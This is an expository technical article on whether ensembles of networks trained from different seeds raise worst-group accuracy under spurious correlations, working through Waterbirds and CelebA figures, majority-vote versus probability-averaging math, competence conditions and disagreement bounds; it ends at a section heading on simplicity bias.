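# Whether ensembling independently trained networks improves worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

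## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and seed ensembles

A seed ensemble combines the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same data with the same recipe but different random seeds. It is one of the simplest ways to improve a classifier, and it usually raises average accuracy. However, a classifier with high average accuracy can still fail systematically on a small part of the data. A common cause is a spurious correlation, in which the network learns to rely on a property of the input that accompanies the label in the training set, then makes errors on examples where that pattern doesn't hold. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't show that an ensemble reduces these errors.

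A *spurious feature* is an input property that predicts the label in the training data but fails to in some group of examples, or after the data distribution shifts. A *core feature* predicts the label in every group. A *group* is the set of examples with the same label and the same spurious attribute (the value of the spurious feature). A *minority group* is rare in training, usually because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label there.

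### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the most familiar example, an image dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background is the spurious feature and the bird is the core feature. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

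The training counts below come from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), and the accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

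*Standard training* (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) minimises the average loss over the training set without regard to groups. Waterbirds on land account for 56 of the 4,795 terms in that average. The resulting network is 97.3% accurate on average but 72.6% accurate on waterbirds on land.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is a useful second dataset because its spurious correlation came with the data, whereas the one in Waterbirds was designed. Sagawa and colleagues use it for the task of predicting whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. By Luo and colleagues' count, only 6% of the blond celebrities are men, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. Liu and colleagues report that standard training reaches 95.6% average accuracy but only 47.2% on blond men, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same network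 correctly classifies 89.1% of blond women and 99.3% of men who are not blond.

### Why the average hides a rare group

Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups and $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ for the accuracy of classifier $f$ on group $g$. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

Average accuracy weights the groups by size. The Waterbirds test set puts each kind of bird on land and on water equally often, unlike the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data. With the figures in the table:

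$$0.730\times 99.3+0.220\times 96.3+0.038\times 73.3+0.012\times 72.6\approx 97.3$$

The last term contributes less than one point. If the network had misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would still have been about 96.5%. The reverse case, where average accuracy rises but worst-group accuracy does not, matters more for ensembles. The two large groups account for about half of the network's average error, so a method that fixed all of their mistakes and none in the minority groups would raise the average to 98.7% and leave worst-group accuracy at 72.6%. A gain in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a gain in the groups where the spurious feature is misleading.

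Average and worst-group accuracy were only loosely related in Sagawa and colleagues' networks. Trained to convergence with ordinary settings, the networks also averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds, but reached only 60.0% on the worst group. Part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' worst-group result may come from tuning, because Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group performance on validation data, which requires group labels. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

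Outside benchmarks, people rarely rebalance the test set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test splits often contain the same correlation as the training data. A network that depends on the correlation therefore keeps scoring well through model selection and evaluation, and its accuracy drops later, when the setting changes.

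Recent measurements of standard training look much like the older ones. Luo and colleagues, using ResNet-50 (a convolutional image network, and the usual choice on these tasks), report worst-group accuracies of 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA. Changing the architecture does not remove the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, report that a vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached 96.21% average accuracy on CelebA and 39.72% on the worst group. Its average was slightly better than the 2021 network's, but its worst-group accuracy was clearly worse. On Waterbirds, the transformer had a lower average than the 2021 network, at 92.89%, and a higher worst-group accuracy, at 78.97%. The widest gap in their results is on chest radiographs, where a ResNet-50 averaged 89.78% and scored 31.21% on its worst group.

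Averages from different papers may not be comparable, because not all papers use the training-share weights. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports plain accuracy over the test images, which averages 93.6% for standard training on Waterbirds. Weighting the group accuracies in the table by their share of the test set would lower the average from 97.3% to about 86% for the same network.

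### What a seed ensemble is

A seed ensemble has $M$ *members*. Each member is a network with the same architecture and settings as the others, trained separately on the same data from its own random seed. Given an input $x$, member $m$ assigns a probability $p_m(y\mid x)$ to each class $y$. The ensemble averages these,

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

and predicts the class with the highest average. Under majority voting, the alternative, each member names its top class and the class with the most votes wins.

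The two rules usually agree, but they can differ when one member is much more confident than the rest. For example, if three members give "waterbird" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40, the average is 0.58, so averaging predicts "waterbird", while the majority vote is two to one for "landbird". Neither rule can overturn a unanimous choice, because if every member gives "waterbird" a probability below one half, the average is also below one half.

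The seed controls the random steps of training. It sets the initial weights and the order in which training examples are batched, both of which affect the path the weights take during gradient descent. If training uses random augmentation, such as cropping or flipping images, the seed also determines which altered copies each ensemble member trains on.

The amount of this randomness depends on the training recipe. Networks for Waterbirds and CelebA usually start from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the output layer, which has to match the new classes, starts from random values. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 models start from such weights and use no augmentation, so a new seed would change little beyond the output layer's starting values and the batch order. Ensemble members trained this way would share most of their starting weights,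 which is a reason to expect them to vary less than "independently trained" suggests.

The members of a seed ensemble share the same data, architecture and objective. They all train on the same 56 waterbirds on land, and the background predicts the label in 95% of cases. Ensembles that train their members on different subsets of the data, or with a loss that encourages them to differ, are different methods.

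### Errors that depend on the seed and errors that do not

Seeds can matter because training data rarely determine a single solution. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes limited datasets as often underspecified, meaning that several hypotheses fit them equally well. A training recipe is underspecified if it can return many models that score alike on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. On Waterbirds, for example, Sagawa and colleagues' converged networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network could do that by recognising birds or by reading the background and memorising 240 exceptions, and zero training error does not distinguish the two.

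Runs with similar average accuracy can differ a good deal in worst-group accuracy. In Roder and Schweighofer's five runs of standard training with a ResNet-50, average accuracy had a spread of 0.4 points around its mean, while worst-group accuracy had a spread of 3.3 points around a mean of 74.9%. For a vision transformer, the spread was 0.6 points for average accuracy and 10.4 points for worst-group accuracy, which had a mean of 63.1%.

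The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land. If each run got each of those images right or wrong independently of the others, worst-group accuracy would vary by only about two points from run to run. The transformer's spread of ten points (read as a standard deviation) suggests that the runs differ in some way that affects many images at once. The obvious candidate is how heavily each run relies on the background, although a shift in the decision boundary could also produce the spread. The spread is also estimated from only five runs.

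To predict how much an ensemble would gain, we need to know which images each member gets wrong. Even a large spread is not enough. An error is *seed-dependent* if some members make it and others don't, and *shared* if every member makes it.

Three ensemble members might each misclassify 30 of 100 waterbirds on land. If all three misclassify the same 30, the majority vote does too, and accuracy stays at 70%. If no two members misclassify the same bird, the vote is right on all 100. The members' individual accuracies are the same in both cases, but their *disagreement rate* is zero in the first and 60% in the second. This rate, also called churn, is the share of examples on which two members predict different classes. In an intermediate case that resembles unequal runs, the members misclassify 20, 30 and 40 birds, and each smaller set of errors is contained in the next larger one. The vote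 then fails on exactly the 30 birds that the middle member misclassifies, so the ensemble does no better than its typical member even though worst-group accuracy varies between members.

Not every shared error comes from the spurious feature. Some birds may be hard to recognise against any background, and some labels are wrong. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note that three species labelled as waterbirds in the dataset should be landbirds. They report that a method designed to protect the worst group reaches 94.1% worst-group accuracy with the corrected labels, compared with 90.6% with the original ones. Under the original labels, a network that correctly identifies one of those species as a landbird counts as wrong whatever its seed, so averaging such networks doesn't remove the error.

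There are two opposed expectations about whether combining members raises worst-group accuracy. The first is that ensembling helps minority groups most. Training examples are scarce there, so members should differ most in their predictions, and Li and colleagues remark that even random initialisation can influence which features a model favours. Averaging would then cancel the idiosyncratic errors. The second is that all members learn the background, because they share the same data, objective and tendency to settle on the simplest predictive feature (simplicity bias), so averaging preserves their common mistakes. A worst-group accuracy of 72.6% is compatible with both. The misclassified 27.4% could be the same birds for every seed or a largely different set each time, and finding out requires comparing the members' predictions image by image.

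## What averaging does to the errors inside one group

The *success rate* $q(x)$ of an image $x$ is the probability, over random seeds, that a newly trained member classifies it correctly. It is 0 if members from every seed misclassify the image, 1 if they all classify it correctly, and in between if the result depends on the seed. The average of $q(x)$ over a group is a single member's expected accuracy on that group, but the effect of a vote depends on how the values are spread.

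### The one-half threshold

Take one example in a two-class task and train an odd number $M$ of members. Their seeds are independent, so each member is right with probability $q=q(x)$ regardless of the others. The majority vote is right with probability

$$V_M(q)=\sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M}\binom{M}{k}q^k(1-q)^{M-k}$$

Now add two members to an ensemble of $M=2m+1$. The new pair can change the result only if a single vote had decided it. A wrong vote with $m$ correct members becomes right if both newcomers are right, and a right vote with $m+1$ correct members becomes wrong if both newcomers are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives

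$$V_{M+2}(q)-V_M(q)=\binom{2m+1}{m}\,[q(1-q)]^{m+1}\,(2q-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so each added pair raises accuracy on this example if $1/2 < q < 1$ and lowers it if $0 < q < 1/2$. Accuracy doesn't change if $q$ is exactly 0 or 1. As the ensemble grows, the fraction of correct members converges to $q$ by the law of large numbers, so the probability that the vote is right approaches 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if $q$ is below it.

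The favourable case is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which he developed to argue for larger juries. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a modern proof and shows that a majority vote is the best way to combine independent, equally accurate voters when their accuracy exceeds one half and both answers are equally likely beforehand. On examples where $q$ is below one half, siding with the minority would work better, but that requires knowing which examples those are.

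Even-sized ensembles can tie, so accuracy does not rise steadily with ensemble size when they are included. Condorcet had already noticed this, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) recount in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*. If a tie counts as an error, for example, adding a second member lowers accuracy on an example from $q$ to $q^2$. The calculations below therefore use odd ensembles.

Averaging $V_M(q(x))$ over the examples in group $g$ gives the ensemble's expected accuracy on that group. As members are added,

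$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(\text{vote of } M)\;\longrightarrow\;\Pr_{x\sim g}\big[q(x)>\tfrac12\big]$$

plus half the share of any examples with $q(x)$ exactly one half. A large ensemble's accuracy on a group is thus the share of the group that most seeds classify correctly. Leaving exact ties aside, its gain over a single member is

$$\Delta_g=\mathbb{E}_g\big[(1-q)\,\mathbf 1\{q>\tfrac12\}\big]-\mathbb{E}_g\big[q\,\mathbf 1\{q<\tfrac12\}\big]$$

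If a fraction $q$ of seeds classify an example correctly, the vote adds $1-q$ to the expected number of correct predictions when most seeds are right and subtracts $q$ when most are wrong, because it overrides the minority. The effect is zero when all seeds agree and largest when $q$ is just above or below one half. With more than two classes, the correct class can win with less than half of the votes, so one half is no longer the exact threshold, but Waterbirds and CelebA are both two-class tasks.

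### What independence means here

Jury theorems have a poor reputation because real voters are rarely independent. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and say it leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a replacement theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

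For a seed ensemble, the assumption holds on any one image and usually fails over a group. Once the image and the training recipe are fixed, nothing connects two members except chance. Over a randomly chosen image from the group, however, one member's failure suggests that the image is hard, which makes the other member's failure more likely. The chance that both are right is the average of $q^2$, and independence would make it the square of the average. The covariance between their successes is the difference between the two:

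$$\mathbb{E}_g[q^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}_g[q]\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}_g(q)$$

Two networks trained from different seeds make independent errors over the group only if every example in it has the same success rate. When the rates differ, a large ensemble can stay well below 100% accuracy on the group because most of its votes are wrong on some images, even though the votes on each image are independent.

A single network's errors on different images may also be correlated, for instance if one run relies unusually heavily on the background. This correlation makes accuracy on the group vary more from one ensemble to another, but it does not change the expected accuracy, which depends only on the $q(x)$ values.

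### Minority groups that a vote harms or helps

Suppose that the majority group holds 95% of the data and every example in it has $q=0.9$, while every example in the minority group has $q=0.4$. A single member averages 87.5%. With five members, the vote is right on the majority group with probability

$$0.9^5+5(0.9)^4(0.1)+10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2=0.991$$

and on the minority group with probability

$$0.4^5+5(0.4)^4(0.6)+10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2=0.317$$

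Average accuracy rises to 95.8%, while minority accuracy falls from 40% to 31.7%. The table shows these figures alongside those for a minority group with mixed success rates.

| Group | Success rates | One member | Vote of five | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group (95% of data) | 0.9 throughout | 90.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Minority group (5% of data) | 0.4 throughout | 40.0% | 31.7% | 0% |
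| These two groups combined | | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95% |
| A mixed minority group | 0.05 on 60%, 0.8 on 40% | 35.0% | 37.8% | 40% |

Average accuracy peaks at about 96.2% with nine members and then declines towards 95%, because by then accuracy on the majority group can barely rise any further while accuracy on the minority group is still falling. That fall is slow, and with 101 members the vote would still be right on about 2% of minority examples.

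In the mixed group, voting helps even though a single member is right only 35% of the time. On the 40% of examples with $q=0.8$, five votes raise accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. On the other 60%, accuracy falls from 5% to 0.1%. Group accuracy rises to 37.8%, and adding more members cannot raise it above 40%. This is roughly the result to expect if networks from nearly every seed relied on the background in most of the group's images, while the rest were easy to recognise. If $q$ were instead 0.35 on every example, five votes would reduce group accuracy from 35% to 23.5%.

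A group's mean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how voting will change its accuracy, or even of whether voting will raise or lower it. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy on one group falls sharply. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble in which 75% of the classifiers always answer class 1 and the rest always answer class 2. If each class makes up half of the data, the members' mean accuracy and the vote's accuracy are both 50%. Within class 2, however, the members average 25% accuracy and the vote is wrong on every example.

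### When one confident member decides the outcome

When an ensemble averages probabilities, one confident member can outweigh two uncertain ones. Suppose three members give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02. A majority vote would be correct, but the average is $(0.55+0.55+0.02)/3=0.37$, so the averaged prediction is wrong. This can happen when the third member relies on the spurious feature. Any probability below 0.40 from that member would bring the average below one half.

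For averaged probabilities, the counterpart of $q(x)$ is the mean probability that members assign to the true class $y$, $\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}[p_m(y\mid x)]$. As the ensemble grows, its prediction becomes right if $\mu(x)>\tfrac12$ and wrong if $\mu(x)<\tfrac12$. Voting and averaging can therefore change accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose two thirds of seeds assign the true class a probability of 0.55 and the rest assign it 0.02, so that $q=0.67$ but $\mu=0.37$. A single member is right 66.7% of the time. Voting among five members raises this to 79.0%, whereas averaging their probabilities lowers it to 13.2%, because the average is right only if all five give 0.55.

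Some ensembles average the scores from which the probabilities are computed, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. This gives an extreme member even more weight. In the three-member example, the true class would have a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.37.

Confidence can also help the group, as it would in the earlier example of probabilities 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40 if the bird is a waterbird. The better rule for a minority group depends on whether the members that use the core feature are more confident there than the members that use the spurious one. Training on data where the spurious feature is nearly always correct may make networks confident when they use it, so averaging is not obviously safer.

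### Log-loss can improve while accuracy falls

There is a well-known argument that averaging cannot hurt, and it is correct for many loss functions. Mattei and Garreau give it in a general form. Let $\bar y_K$ be the average prediction of $K$ members and let $L$ be a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses. Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, is convex in the predicted probabilities: it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The theorem also needs the members to be exchangeable, so that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independently seeded networks satisfy this. Then

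$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar y_K)]\le \mathbb{E}[L(\bar y_{K-1})]$$

The proof starts by leaving out each of the $K$ members in turn and averaging the rest. The mean of these $K$ smaller averages is $\bar y_K$, so by convexity the loss of $\bar y_K$ is at most the mean of their losses. Because the members are exchangeable, every ensemble of $K-1$ members has the same expected loss, so the expected loss with $K$ members is at most that with $K-1$. Mattei and Garreau credit the first version of the result to Marshall and Proschan, who proved it in 1965 in a different context.

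The theorem applies to each test example separately, so it applies to every group, however rare. Adding members cannot raise expected log-loss on waterbirds on land, for example. Accuracy has no such guarantee because classification error is not convex. It jumps from zero to one when the true class no longer has the highest score.

Mattei and Garreau prove a different theorem for classification error. As members are added, the ensemble approaches a limiting prediction. In a two-class task, the expected error eventually falls with each new member if that prediction is correct and rises if it is wrong. The theorem assumes independent members and some regularity in how their outputs vary. In particular, a single member must have some chance of predicting the class opposite the limiting prediction, since otherwise adding members would not change the expected error.

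Because the result holds only "eventually", a small ensemble can behave differently from a large one. When Mattei and Garreau averaged people's predictions of film ratings, two non-convex losses for one film first fell and then rose as the crowd grew. By the formula above, this reversal can't happen on a single example when an odd number of seeds vote, but it can when their probabilities are averaged.

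A numerical example makes the difference between the two measures concrete. Suppose that on every example in a minority group, 40% of seeds give the true class a probability of 0.6 and 60% give it 0.1. A single member is right 40% of the time, with expected log-loss

$$-0.4\ln 0.6-0.6\ln 0.1=1.59$$

The mean probability of the true class is $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.3$, so a very large ensemble has a log-loss of $-\ln 0.3=1.20$. The loss improves because the ensemble avoids confident mistakes, which log-loss penalizes heavily. Its accuracy is zero because it always gives the true class a probability below one half.

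Squared error shows where such an improvement comes from. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance, over seeds, of the probability given to the true class, the expected squared error of an average of $K$ members is

$$(1-\mu)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term, and by the same amount whether $\mu$ is above or below one half. If predictions vary most across seeds in the rare groups, squared error will also fall most there. That result would describe the loss accurately but could be quite misleading about worst-group accuracy.

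Mattei and Garreau observed the split on medical images. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,548 images to distinguish melanoma from a benign skin lesion, and tested it on 443. They formed ensembles by dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and averaged the predictions. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the images where the limiting prediction was right and fell on those where it was wrong, with no clear trend over the whole test set. Cross-entropy fell on both sets of images. The ensemble members were variants of one trained network, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how much networks trained separately from different seeds differ.

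### When a vote is guaranteed not to hurt

A useful guarantee would cover accuracy itself. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, supply one for majority votes. They write $W(x)=1-q(x)$ for the share of classifiers that err on example $x$, and call an ensemble *competent* if, for every $t$ from 0 to one half,

$$\Pr\big(W\in[t,\tfrac12)\big)\;\ge\;\Pr\big(W\in[\tfrac12,1-t]\big)$$

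Where most members are right, voting gains $W=1-q$ in accuracy over the average member. Where most are wrong, it loses $1-W=q$. The left-hand side of the condition is the share of examples with a gain of at least $t$, and the right-hand side is the share with a loss of at least $t$. An ensemble is competent if the first share is at least as large as the second for every $t$. The total gain is then at least as large as the total loss, so the vote is at least as accurate as its members are on average.

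At $t=0$ the condition requires the vote to be right on at least half of the examples. Near $t=\tfrac12$ it compares only how often narrow majorities are right and how often they are wrong, because these majorities produce the largest gains and losses. An ensemble can be confidently right more often than confidently wrong and still fail the condition. Suppose all members are right on 90% of examples, and 45% of members are right on each of the remaining 10%. The ensemble is never confidently wrong, but voting lowers accuracy from the members' average of 94.5% to 90%.

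At $t=\tfrac12$, the condition fails if the classifiers split evenly on any example, which can easily happen when the ensemble has an even number of them. Kim and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds under a slightly weaker condition combined with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Competence guarantees that voting does no harm, but voting can also help a group that is not competent. The mixed minority group above is not competent, because the majority vote is wrong on most of its examples, yet voting still raises its accuracy from 35% towards 40%.

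### How much disagreement can buy

Theisen and colleagues also relate the size of the improvement to the disagreement rate. Write $\bar L$ for the members' mean error rate, $L_{\mathrm{vote}}$ for the vote's error rate and $\bar D$ for the expected disagreement rate between two independently drawn members. The *error improvement rate* (EIR), which they call the ensemble improvement rate, is the fraction of the members' error that voting removes. The *disagreement-error ratio* (DER) compares how often members disagree with how often they err:

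$$\mathrm{EIR}=\frac{\bar L-L_{\mathrm{vote}}}{\bar L},\qquad \mathrm{DER}=\frac{\bar D}{\bar L}$$

For a competent ensemble in a two-class task,

$$\mathrm{DER}\;\ge\;\mathrm{EIR}\;\ge\;\max(\mathrm{DER}-1,\;0)$$

The upper bound does not depend on competence. Multiplying it by $\bar L$ shows that the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the disagreement rate, so ensembling cannot help much in a group where members rarely disagree. Suppose that members average 72.6% accuracy on waterbirds on land and that two seeds disagree on 10% of those birds. A vote could then reach at most 82.6%, however many members it had. If the seeds disagreed on only 2%, the limit would be 74.6%.

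In a two-class task, two seeds are both wrong on an example with probability $W^2$, which averages $\bar L-\tfrac12\bar D$ over the data. The lower bound $\mathrm{EIR}\ge\mathrm{DER}-1$ therefore means that a competent vote errs at most twice as often as two seeds err together. With 27.4% error and 10% disagreement, two seeds are both wrong on 22.4% of the birds, so the bound allows an error of up to 44.8%. That doesn't help here, so the only guarantee is the one from competence itself, that the error will not exceed 27.4%.

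High disagreement between seeds does not imply that voting helps a group unless the seeds are competent on that group. In the example with $q=0.9$ and $q=0.4$, the disagreement rate is $2q(1-q)$, so two seeds disagree on 18% of the majority group and 48% of the minority group, yet voting harms the minority group. This weakens the argument that ensembles should help rare groups most because seeds differ most there. The seeds would also have to be right more often than wrong on most of the examples they disagree on.

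Theisen and colleagues tested competence on held-out data and found that it usually held, including for image classifiers on shifted and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, perhaps because the test sets were small. The improvement rate also correlated with the disagreement-error ratio, at 0.96 or higher in six of eight settings.

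In their experiments, networks that fit the training data perfectly tended to disagree less relative to their error, and voting improved them less. Every CIFAR-10 ensemble with a disagreement-error ratio below one consisted of such networks. Fine-tuned language models, which were large relative to their training sets, also had ratios below one on all seven tasks. Sagawa and colleagues' converged Waterbirds networks likewise started from pretrained weights and classified every training image correctly, so voting would probably improve their overall accuracy only modestly.

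All of these tests pool the whole test set, so they can miss a group on which the ensemble is incompetent. Suppose that a minority group makes up 5% of the data and has $q=0.4$ throughout, while the majority group has $q=0.6$ on another 5% of the data and $q=0.9$ on the remaining 90%. The ensemble is competent overall because the narrowly correct votes in the majority group offset the narrowly wrong votes in the minority group, but accuracy in the minority group still falls to zero.

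### Competence within a group

The remedy is to require competence separately in each group. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) do this for medical images in *OxEnsemble*. They focus on missed diagnoses, so they look at recall (the share of sick patients a classifier identifies) for each age group, skin type or race. The sick patients in each category share a label and an attribute, so they form a group in the sense used here, and recall is the accuracy on that group.

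Rystrøm and colleagues call an ensemble *restricted groupwise competent* if the competence condition holds, with strict inequality, among the positive cases of every category. The theorems of Theisen and colleagues make no assumption about which data they apply to, so they carry over group by group:

$$\mathrm{DER}_g\;\ge\;\mathrm{EIR}_g\;\ge\;\max(\mathrm{DER}_g-1,\;0)$$

If every group is competent, voting cannot lower any group's recall below the members' average for that group. So if each member meets a minimum recall in every group, the vote does too. The same argument, applied to all label-attribute combinations, would keep worst-group accuracy at or above that minimum.

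Averaging can improve accuracy in every group and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose each network independently classifies any example correctly with probability $q=0.9$ in one group and $q=0.6$ in another. A majority vote of five networks raises accuracy from 90% to 99.1% in the first group and from 60% to 68.3% in the second, so the gap grows from 30 points to 30.9. Rystrøm and colleagues accordingly obtain only loose bounds for equality between groups, and they argue that a minimum rate matters more in medicine.

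Their result is that when the members' errors are independent, the ensemble is competent in a group if each member's recall there exceeds 50%, and not if recall is below 50%. In their experiments with constrained members, they also found no competent group at a minimum recall below 50%.

The threshold relies heavily on independence. The proof uses a member's recall as its chance of success on every example in the group. As shown above, independence over a group requires all its examples to have the same success rate across seeds. In that case, the 50% rule is the one-half threshold for $q(x)$ applied to the whole group at once.

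When success rates vary across examples, voting can lower a group's accuracy even if single members average well above 50%. Suppose that every seed is right on 60% of the group, and that 40% of seeds are right on each of the other examples. A single member then averages 76%, close to the accuracies reported for the worst group on Waterbirds. A vote among five members gets 72.7%, and accuracy approaches 60% as more members are added. The opposite happens in the mixed minority group, where accuracy is below 50% and voting improves it. The 50% rule is therefore reliable only if success rates are fairly similar across the group, which seems unlikely for photographs in which some birds are much easier to see than others.

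Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold depends on independence, and note that some threshold must exist without it, because perfect recall leaves no errors. But in general, without independence, no average recall below 100% guarantees that the majority vote will be at least as accurate as the average member. Theisen and colleagues construct an ensemble in which slightly fewer than half of the classifiers are perfect and all the others fail on the same small set of examples. If that set is 2% of the group, the members average about 99% and the majority vote scores 98%.

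Small groups bring a further difficulty, since a measured recall above 50% may be luck. To allow for this, Rystrøm and colleagues raise the recall required on validation data to

$$0.5+\tfrac12\,z\,\sqrt{\tfrac1m+\tfrac1n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of positive cases in the validation and test sets, and $z$ is set by the desired level of confidence. With 60 cases in each set and a 5% significance level ($z=1.645$), the requirement is 65%. The margin covers sampling error only, and the result still depends on the members being independent over the group.

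Anyone with labelled examples from the group can check competence by counting how many members err on each one. They can also use those labels to measure the vote's accuracy on the group, so the check adds little to the assessment of an existing ensemble. It is more useful for explaining a result or judging whether more members would help. Five members are rather few for judging that, because an example with $q=0.4$ will appear to have a correct majority 31.7% of the time.

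### A ceiling at twice the mean accuracy

One limit on a group's accuracy needs neither competence nor independence. In a two-class task, a majority vote can be at most twice as accurate on a group as its members are on average. For each example $x$, let $S(x)$ be the fraction of members that classify it correctly. If the vote is right, at least half of the members are right, so $2S(x)\ge1$. If the vote is wrong, $2S(x)$ is still at least zero. In both cases,

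$$\mathbf 1\{\text{vote right on }x\}\;\le\;2S(x)$$

Averaging over the group gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(\text{vote})\;\le\;2\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Acc}_g(f_m)$$

where $f_m$ is member $m$. Theisen and colleagues give the mirror image of this argument for errors, which shows that a vote errs at most twice as often as its members do on average.

The ceiling is somewhat lower for an ensemble with an odd number of members, because a correct majority needs at least $(M+1)/2$ correct members. The factor of two becomes $2M/(M+1)$, which is 1.5 for three members and 1.67 for five. The ensemble reaches this ceiling only if exactly $(M+1)/2$ members are correct on every example it gets right and none are correct on the examples it gets wrong. Networks trained from independent seeds would hardly ever produce this pattern.

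The proof relies on counting votes, so it does not apply to averaged probabilities, where one confident member can outweigh the others. The corresponding ceiling for averaging is twice the mean probability that members give to the true class. The proof is also limited to two classes, because with more classes the true class can win with fewer than half of the votes.

These bounds are loose for groups of middling accuracy. If members average 72.6% on waterbirds on land, a vote could score anywhere from 45.2% to 100%. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues' network classified 47.2% of blond men correctly, and a vote among five members with that average accuracy could reach at most 78.7%. The upper bound is much tighter when members almost always fail. Sagawa and colleagues' briefly trained Waterbirds network, for example, scored 6.7% on its worst group. If networks trained from other seeds averaged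 the same on that group, a vote among five could not exceed 11.2%, and a vote among any number could not exceed 13.4%.

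## Why networks trained from different seeds adopt the same spurious feature

If all members of a seed ensemble rely on the same spurious feature, success rates will be close to zero on many minority examples. The main reason to expect members to share a feature is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones.

### How a simple feature uses up the gradient

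In a two-class task trained with log-loss, each example contributes to the weight update in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. At the start of training, that probability is about one half for every example, so all examples contribute about equally.

Suppose that the background matches the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples, and that the network gives probability $p$ to the class that the background suggests. Majority examples push the network to rely more on the background and minority examples push it to rely less. The net pull is

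$$(1-\lambda)(1-p)-\lambda p=1-\lambda-p$$

The core feature agrees with the label everywhere, so for it the two terms add up instead:

$$(1-\lambda)(1-p)+\lambda p$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, as in Waterbirds, the pull starts at 0.45 for the background and 0.50 for the core feature. If both were equally easy to learn, the core feature would have a slight advantage. But a harder feature, such as a bird's shape, requires many units to combine their inputs in a particular way. Until they begin to, changing any single weight hardly improves the predictions, so the 0.50 pull has very little effect.

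Meanwhile, $p$ rises as the network learns the background. When $p$ reaches 0.95, the pull towards the background is zero, and the pull towards the core feature has fallen to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)=0.095$, about a fifth of its initial value. With $\lambda=0.01$, only 4% of the initial value would remain, and with a perfect correlation, none would. This loss of training signal is sometimes called gradient starvation.

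The random starting weights affect which units learn the background first and how quickly, but not the pull towards it, which is an average over the training data. A wide network will nearly always have some units that respond to the background. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) makes a related point using handwritten digits tinted red or green so that colour matches the label 90% of the time. Colour accounts for about 25% of the variance in the raw pixels, and networks readily learn high-variance features early in training. Colour's advantage comes from the dataset, so it is present whatever the starting weights.

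The seed also sets the order of the training batches, which could matter if the earliest batches have a lasting effect. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that a network's later reliance on a cue depends on how reliable the cue was early in training. But reshuffling hardly changes early reliability, because in random batches of 128 Waterbirds images, the background would match the label in 95% of images, give or take about two points.

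### Simplicity as a count of linear pieces

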